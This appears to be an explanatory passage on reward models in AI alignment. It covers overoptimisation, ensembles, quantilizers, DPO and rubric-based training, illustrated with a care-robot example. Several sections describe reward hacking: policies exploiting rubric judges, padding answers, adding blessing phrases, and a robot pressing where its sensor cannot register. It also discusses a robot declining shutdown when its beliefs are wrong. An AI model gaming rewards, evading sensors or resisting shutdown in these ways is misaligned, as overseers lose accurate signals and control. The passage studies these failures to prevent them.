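- *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also trained policies with 17 reward models. Scores on its own benchmark explained over 60% of the variation in the results, and scores on an older multilingual one less than 10%.
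- *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning. Choosing the right response predicted the trained policy's quality only weakly, while a score that also checked the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 with it on one dataset.
- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims a much higher correlation than other benchmarks with both best-of-$n$ selection and reinforcement learning.

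In three of these four cases, the people who built the benchmark also chose the tasks it had to predict. A high correlation is therefore good evidence only for similar uses.

### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues offer a reason why a reward's accuracy is a better guide to how it performs in selection than in training. Best-of-$n$ selection depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores, and it slows down when the scores are nearly equal. Reward variance measures how far apart the scores are for the responses a particular policy is likely to write. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses.

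By the theorem, the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. If every difference between scores shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the order stays the same, but the variance falls by a factor of a million and the minimum time becomes 100 times longer. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 would undo this, so the team put all its reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

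In the experiments, a public reward model served as the true reward. The team made a copy of it that was perfectly accurate but had smaller differences between rewards. The copy trained the policy more slowly than several reward models that misranked over a third of the pairs of the policy's own responses. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of these inaccurate models even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated with reward variance at 0.83 and with an average of variance and accuracy at 0.94, while its correlation with accuracy alone was negative. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which was the copy designed to be accurate and slow.

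High variance in a learned reward makes training fast, but it doesn't ensure that training improves the true reward. One public reward model had the highest variance for every policy tested. Training on it raised its own score the most, but the true reward didn't rise as much because the model was inaccurate. With longer training on an imperfect reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

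Some errors in a learned reward can even help. Suppose a policy gives a poor answer 60% of the time, a mediocre one 38% and an excellent one 2%, with true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. In the simplified setting of *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), training pushes each answer by its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average.

| Answer | Push with the true reward | Push if the mediocre answer scores 0 |
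|---|---|---|
| Poor | −0.149 | −0.012 |
| Mediocre | 0.134 | −0.008 |
| Excellent | 0.015 | 0.020 |

With the true reward, training pushes up the probability of the mediocre answer nearly nine times as strongly as that of the excellent one, and may get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. Scoring the mediocre answer as poor lowers accuracy but steers the policy towards the excellent answer. Shang and colleagues developed versions of accuracy that weight mistakes by how much they harm training. These usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

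There is a proof that errors on very rare responses hardly matter, but it requires those responses to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts, so it provides little reassurance about long training.

### Equally clean washes, gentle and rough

A care robot's reward could do well on several of these tests and still give no weight to gentleness. Suppose 80% of the held-out pairs differ in cleanliness and the other 20% differ only in gentleness. A reward that ranks 98% of the first kind correctly and 50% of the second, no better than chance, has an overall accuracy of 88%.

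The engineers can avoid this with a matched-success test. They prepare washes that clean the same patches equally well and differ only in how the hand treats the arm, using a dummy arm for the roughest ones. The set should also separate gentleness from its usual companions. If all the gentle washes are slow, a reward for slowness will pass. A small version might produce these scores:

| Wash, all equally clean | Largest impact (N) | Learned reward |
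|---|---|---|
| Slow and gentle | 1 | 3.1 |
| Fast and gentle | 1 | 2.2 |
| Slow and rough | 5 | 2.9 |
| Fast and rough | 5 | 1.8 |

The reward ranks the gentle wash higher in three of the four pairs that compare a gentle wash with a rough one. Its mistake on the fourth shows that it gives too little weight to gentleness, adding only 0.2 to 0.4 points for being gentle but about 1 point for slowing down. A robot trained on this reward would learn to move slowly, and would press hard whenever doing so gained it half a point for cleanliness.

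The sizes of the gaps between rewards matter as well as their order, since a reward can rank forces correctly and still score them almost the same, as Assistax's does for 6 and 60 newtons. The number of pairs also matters, because even if the reward ranks all of 60 independent pairs correctly, its true error rate on such pairs could plausibly be as high as 5%.

After training, the engineers repeat the test on washes by the trained robot. They ask the person which of two equally clean washes was gentler, and check whether the reward agrees. If agreement has dropped from 95% to 60%, the robot has learned to wash in ways that the reward misjudges. Agreement could also stay high while every wash gets rougher, so the engineers should compare the forces with those from before training. If the reward model uses the robot's own force sensor, they need a second sensor for this check, because the robot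 may have learned to press where the first one doesn't register it.

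## Methods that depend less on one fixed reward

If testing shows that a learned reward misjudges the trained robot's washes, the engineers can correct the reward or change the training so that the reward's errors do less damage. Researchers have tried both, and each method addresses only some failures.

### New comparisons of the latest behaviour

The robot that moved a spoon behind the patient's head had a reward fitted to old recordings. The simplest correction would have been to show people the new behaviour, add their choices to the data and refit the reward, as Christiano and colleagues did throughout the backflip experiment. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a system playing the video game *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

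New comparisons are efficient because they concentrate on the answers that training has made common. In Gans's example, the base policy gives the overrated answer 2% of the time, so only 4% of random pairs contain it. At an optimisation strength of 200, the policy does so 69% of the time, and 90% of pairs contain the answer. If people dislike the answer, the refitted reward will soon reflect that.

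But people may not dislike it, because they rewarded its spurious feature in the first comparisons and may well do so again. The engineers should also keep the old comparisons, in case a new robot has to learn from the same reward.

### Several reward models instead of one

Refitting corrects an error after the policy has found it. An ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately on the same task, can sometimes flag the error beforehand. Models fitted to the same comparisons tend to agree about familiar behaviour and disagree about behaviour unlike anything in the data. Engineers can therefore use the lowest score in the group, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. Suppose five models score three washes from silent video:

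| Wash | Five scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gentle wash | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Hand circling fast above the arm | −2, 1, 4, 8, 9 | 4.0 | −2 |
| Hard press that looks normal | 3.3, 3.4, 3.4, 3.4, 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

A robot trained on the average of the five models' scores would circle above the arm. Training on the lowest score instead prevents this, but the hard press still scores higher than the gentle wash because all five models lack the same information.

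Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested both kinds of cautious scoring in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. Cautious scoring practically eliminated overoptimisation with best-of-$n$ selection, but only reduced it with reinforcement learning, where preventing it also required a small KL penalty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* Their ensembles beat single reward models, especially when the members were pretrained separately, but policies still exploited errors that all the members shared.

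Ensembles also take a lot of compute. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) instead represents uncertainty within a single model. The model describes each response by a list of factors, most of them zero, and multiplies each factor by a weight shared across all responses. Both the factors and the weights are probability distributions, so the reward is uncertain too. Keeping most factors at zero is meant to stop the model from relying on incidental features such as length. Duan and colleagues report less overoptimisation than with standard reward models. Their method covers both noise in people's choices and the model's uncertainty from limited data. The difference matters in practice because collecting more comparisons reduces the second but doesn't resolve disagreement between people.

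### Stopping early, or choosing from ordinary behaviour

Engineers who doubt a reward can also optimise it less, stopping near the point where behaviour is best. To find that point, they need a measure other than the reward, such as careful human judgements at regular checkpoints. With 200 judgements per checkpoint, a drop in acceptability from 86% to 78%, as in Gans's example, is only about two standard errors, so they could easily miss smaller declines.

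Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits in advance how strongly a system optimises its proxy reward. Her paper, which the AI safety research institute MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015), starts from systems that maximise a goal that omits something people care about. For example, a system might have the goal of making money on the stock market, with nothing in that goal about avoiding a crash. A quantilizer ranks ordinary behaviour by the proxy reward and chooses at random from the top fraction $q$.

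The base policy for Gans's three answers is ordinary behaviour. The rare answer scores highest, so the top 10% consists of all the rare answers (2% of all answers) and some of the good ones (8%).

| Fraction $q$ | Good | Middling | Rare | Expected acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (base policy) | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.70 |
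| 2% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

At $q = 50\%$, the quantilizer does slightly better than the KL penalty does at its best. At this setting, it at most doubles the probability of any answer, whereas the penalised policy had more than tripled the probability of the rare answer by the time it peaked. But at $q = 5\%$, the result is worse than doing nothing.

A quantilizer makes no behaviour more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so expected harm can grow by at most that factor, however wrong the reward is. If one in 10,000 ordinary washes injures someone, a quantilizer with $q = 10\%$ can injure someone in at most one wash in 1,000. Best-of-$n$ selection has a similar guarantee, with $n$ in place of $1/q$. The cap on probabilities also prevents the exploitation of heavy-tailed errors that a KL penalty allows, because that requires making a few outputs thousands of times as likely.

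The guarantee depends on the ordinary behaviour being good. *When to use quantilization*, an essay on LessWrong, defends a version of this assumption: people who write a reward may forget some possible failures, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The assumption is reasonable for washes recorded from skilled carers. According to the essay, it is less certain for fully general, autonomous tasks, where ordinary actions could have complex and enormous consequences much later.

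The robot should also choose among whole washes, because choosing from the top half of its options at each of 20 steps could make a particular sequence $2^{20}$ (about a million) times more likely. A quantilizer can't produce a wash that the carers would never have given, which is a drawback if none of them was gentle enough.

### A separate cost for harm

Limiting optimisation treats all errors alike, although people usually care more about avoiding injury than about getting the cleanest arm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) handled helpfulness and harmfulness separately. Annotators judged separately which response was more helpful and which was more harmful, and also labelled each response as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness judgements trained a reward model. The harmfulness judgements and safety labels trained a cost model, with the labels fixing its zero point so that unsafe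 responses should score above zero and safe ones below.

Training then maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below a limit. In practice, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x, y)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C(x, y)]$$

where $R$ is the reward, $C$ the cost and $\lambda$ the price of harm. The price rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls once it doesn't, so nobody has to guess a fixed weight for safety.

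The team trained the model in three rounds, with new comparisons in each. In the team's own evaluation, the share of harmful responses fell from about 53% in the starting model to about 2.5% after the third round. This drop can't be attributed entirely to the separate cost model, because the rounds also updated the data.

A limit on expected cost still allows harm. Suppose the limit is zero, 99 very safe washes have a cost of −1 each, and one wash injures the person and has a cost of 90. The safe washes offset the injury, so the average is −0.09 and the robot meets the limit. Engineers can avoid this by counting every safe wash as zero, or by limiting the share of unsafe washes. But any such limit above zero still permits some injuries, and a limit of exactly zero may leave the robot with nothing it can do.

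The cost model is also a learned proxy, so training will favour washes whose cost it underestimates, just as it favours washes whose reward is overestimated. If a certain injury must never happen, the protection has to be something that doesn't depend on the learned scores, such as motors too weak to cause it.

### The reward as evidence about what people want

So far the robot has treated its reward as the goal, with various precautions. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat a written reward as evidence instead. Engineers write a reward with particular situations in mind and check that it works there. The robot should therefore ask which true rewards would have led sensible engineers to write this one:

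$$P(\text{true reward} \mid \text{written reward}) \propto P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{true reward})\; P(\text{true reward})$$

The first factor on the right is high if the written reward produces behaviour that scores well under the true reward in the situations the engineers had in mind.

Suppose the engineers tested their written reward on healthy arms, and the robot now has to wash a bruised one. One candidate for the true reward gives pressing on a bruise a value of 0, and another gives it −10. Both would have produced the same washes in the tests, so the written reward is equally good evidence for each. If the two were equally likely before, each still has a probability of 0.5. Washing over the bruise gains 1 for cleanliness, so its expected value is $1 - 0.5 \times 10 = -4$. The robot therefore leaves the bruise alone, whereas a robot that took the written reward literally would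 scrub it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds, where a robot encountered lava that its designer hadn't considered. Planning cautiously over the possible true rewards helped the robot avoid the lava. Such caution can also make the robot avoid harmless new objects, such as a sponge, because it has little evidence about them either.

Assistance games extend this idea from one written reward to everything a person does. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues describe a game played by a person and a robot. Both get the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so both benefit when the person teaches and the robot watches. For example, a person might demonstrate a slow stroke near a sore elbow to show the robot what matters, even if a quicker one would have been fine that day.

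A related paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), uses the robot's uncertainty to explain why it would let a person stop it. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that a stroke is worth 3 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −4. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the robot waits for a person who always answers correctly, the stroke happens only when it is good, so waiting has the highest expected value, $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$.

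But all this depends on the robot's model of the person. If it believes that the person answers wrongly half the time, waiting is worth only $0.5 \times 1.8 - 0.5 \times 1.6 = 0.1$, so it goes ahead without asking, even if the person is in fact perfectly reliable. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey argues similarly that mistakes in how engineers program the robot's beliefs can remove its reason to accept being switched off.

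An incomplete list of possible rewards is just as bad. Suppose a robot washing a person considers only rewards for cleanliness and speed. If the person pulls their arm away in pain, the robot may conclude that they want a faster wash and speed up. More observations won't correct this, because the robot assigned the true explanation zero probability at the start. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies here, since the robot can't infer from behaviour alone how people make mistakes. Assistance games handle uncertainty better than ordinary preference learning does, but they still need a roughly correct model of the human.

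### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits the policy directly to the comparisons. It is simpler and more stable than reinforcement learning against a separate reward model, and it needs less computation.

The reward is still there, however. The best policy under a KL penalty, given earlier, makes each response more probable according to its reward. Solving that formula for the reward gives

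$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \text{constant}$$

where $\pi$ is the trained policy and $\pi_0$ the base policy. Any change in the policy therefore implies a reward: responses that have become more probable score higher. The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the formula goes into the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_0(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_0(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

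Suppose people choose one response over another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Small changes to each word can produce a factor this large. If each of 200 words becomes 5% more probable, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times as probable.

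DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, so it keeps that model's assumptions about how people choose and also loses hidden context. Nash learning drops that model and works with the choice probabilities directly. DPO also controls only the relative probability of the responses in each pair. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses both start at 1%, and training moves them to 0.5% and 0.1%. The training loss falls because the chosen response is now five times as probable as the other. But 1.4 percentage points of probability have gone to responses that may never have appeared in any comparison.

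*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that models trained with DPO and similar methods often began to get worse before finishing one pass through the data. Removing the reward model therefore doesn't remove overoptimisation, and arguably makes it harder to diagnose, since the implied reward is defined only relative to the base policy and changes whenever the trained policy does.

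### Written principles and rubrics

All of these methods still rely on scores or choices that don't include reasons. Another approach is to write the reasons down. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues gave a language model a short list of principles about harmful behaviour. The model used them to criticise and rewrite its own answers. A model then chose between pairs of answers according to a principle, and those choices trained the reward model for harmlessness. People can read and debate such a list, which they can't do with a network's weights. But the policy still optimises a learned reward, and as the experiments on Anthropic's constitution showed, models can apply the same principles differently.

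Rubrics are more specific. Each prompt gets its own list of criteria, a judge model decides whether the response meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge decides the response meets it and 0 if not. Engineers can see which criteria a response met and can change one that causes trouble. The axis-by-axis comparisons in robotics have a similar advantage, but people do the judging there.

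A good rubric is hard to write even for a simple question. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from a public training set, for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. Two of its 16 criteria call for a brief, focused answer, but others require a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and the exact phrase "ligament laxity", so a doctor who replied "usually between one and four" would score badly.

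### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Several experiments in 2026 found that training on such rubrics raised the score but lowered the quality of the answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative because it separates mistakes in judging the criteria from gaps in the rubric. The researchers trained language models on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge, and checked the results with a panel of three frontier models.

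To measure the judges' mistakes, the researchers took the criteria that a judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected. During medical training, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the answer never made, or credited answers for being roughly on topic.

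A better judge wasn't enough, though. On the medical questions, the team compared the model trained with the strong judge to the model it had started from. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same kind of judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after training |
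|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or tedious. The trained models wrote much longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

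This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, and they ran each configuration only once. The panel consisted of models, which may share blind spots. Its judgements of individual criteria agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but that doesn't validate its judgements of overall quality.

The same team found an easily measured signal for when to stop training. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how probable those answers would have been without it. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's peak, whereas the training reward was still at or near its highest when training ended. Engineers can use the signal to detect when the policy has stopped learning from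 the rubric, but not to judge whether the rubric is a good one.

### Dropping criteria at random

A rubric that stays the same throughout training lets a policy rely on tricks, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well-organized". Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step. They score all responses to a prompt with the same shortened rubric, so the scores remain comparable, and they use the full rubric for testing.

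They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters against a weaker judge, then had a stronger judge grade the models' answers to questions from other datasets. The stronger judge gave the largest model these scores:

| Training | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
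| About 50% dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

"Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600. Dropout helped late in training, but the best scores with and without it were close. All the science runs peaked near step 200 and then fell, by 21.5 points with the full rubric and by 16.4 with half of it dropped, so dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. An engineer who could recognise the peak and stop there would get 67.5% on science without dropout, ten points more than dropout achieves late in training.

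This fits the mathematics. Before the scores are standardised, dropping each criterion with probability $f$ multiplies its average contribution by $1 - f$, so training still favours the same answers on average. The random dropping adds noise, which is greatest for an answer whose advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only as an intuition.

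Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of randomly leaving criteria out. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping them together raises that to 50% and improved scores late in training by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, presumably because too little of the rubric remained. Nearly all of these results come from single training runs.

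Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) independently tested rubric dropout with a smaller model in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. Dropout raised late scores on all four of their benchmarks by 1.3 to 4.2 points, which makes the basic finding more credible.

### Balancing the rubric and filling its gaps

Dropout can't restore a quality that the rubric lacks, and it doesn't stop a quality with many criteria from outweighing one with few. Xia and colleagues address the second problem by grouping criteria into broad dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. Responses to the same prompt compete within each dimension, and the dimensions then count equally. Suppose a rubric has 18 criteria for content and 2 for style, all with the same weight:

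| Answer | Content | Style | Ordinary reward | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| B | 15 of 18 | 2 of 2 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| C | 12 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 0.60 | −0.97 |

The balanced score is the average number of standard deviations by which an answer beats the group. Answer A has the highest ordinary reward, but B scores higher when style counts as much as content. In late training on chat prompts, balancing scored 72.5 on a standard benchmark, compared with 67.4 for the ordinary reward and 69.5 for the better version of dropout. On medical prompts, where the criteria were already more evenly spread, balancing did about as well as dropout. Equal weighting is also a choice, and the result depends on how someone defines the dimensions.

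Xia and colleagues also use an ordinary reward model to fill gaps in the rubric. They subtract the part of its score that the rubric dimensions can predict and use the remainder as another dimension. This may restore qualities that nobody wrote down, but it can also bring back whatever biases the reward model has.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, penalise padding directly. They define an answer's precision as the share of its sentences that are both correct and necessary for meeting the rubric, and its coverage as the weighted share of criteria it meets. The reward is a harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. With equal weights, an answer with 90% coverage and 20% precision scores 0.33, while one with 80% coverage and 70% precision scores 0.75. On one set of medical questions, a judge model preferred the trained policy's answers to the original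 model's 10.6% of the time when the policy was trained on coverage alone, and 68.0% of the time when the reward included precision. Coverage was about the same in both cases.

A long list of minor merits can outweigh a critical failure, so such failures need different treatment. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for questions about images that marks some criteria as essential and sets the whole reward to zero if a response clearly fails one. Training still optimizes the average reward, so this does not strictly prohibit these failures. A policy that fails an essential criterion 1% of the time and otherwise earns 0.90 has an expected reward of about 0.89, which beats a policy that never fails and earns 0.80.

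Other methods change the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training starts, and *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to revise criteria during training. Revising criteria during training is the rubric equivalent of collecting new comparisons, and it has the same weakness, since it only works if whoever or whatever revises the criteria recognises the error.

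### Tone and gentleness

These experiments provide little evidence about manner. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't rate tone. Xia and colleagues tracked communication style, which stagnated while the total score rose, but about a third of that dimension's weight was for conciseness. In Yang and colleagues' test on medical answers, the stronger judge accepted 35.4% of the communication criteria for the largest model without dropout, 37.6% with 30% dropped and 35.9% with 50% dropped. Those differences are very small for a single run. Good communication in this sense also isn't the same as kindness.

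The closest thing to a test of tone is in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which describes a judge deliberately built to give a bonus for blessing phrases. On health questions, the policy was exploiting the bonus by about step 68, earlier than any other planted bias. Its score on a health benchmark was 42.8 before training and 43.2 after, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus. On an instruction-following dataset, where such phrases were presumably rare, the policy never exploited the bonus. A criterion like "uses caring language" could go wrong in the same way, since a policy can add caring phrases without taking anything about the person into account.

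Ryu and colleagues' reward could cause the opposite problem. A sentence that only comforts a frightened patient meets no criterion unless the rubric asks for comfort, so it would probably count as unnecessary and lower the reward.

None of these studies covers physical gentleness. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, come closer with the example of a car that should drive smoothly. They ask why each objective matters until they reach something more basic, in this case the passenger's comfort, and then look for a way to measure it. For the care robot, asking why a wash should be gentle might lead to avoiding pain, skin damage and fear. A force sensor helps with the first two, but asking the person may be the only good way to measure fear.

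Shi and Knox then fit the weights by asking people to choose between invented examples. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. With two measures and positive weights, their relative weight can be expressed as an angle between 0 and 90 degrees, and seven well-chosen questions narrow it to a range of less than one degree. This takes far fewer comparisons than the hundreds in the backflip experiment, but it assumes that every answer is right. A wrong answer to the first question permanently rules out the true weights.
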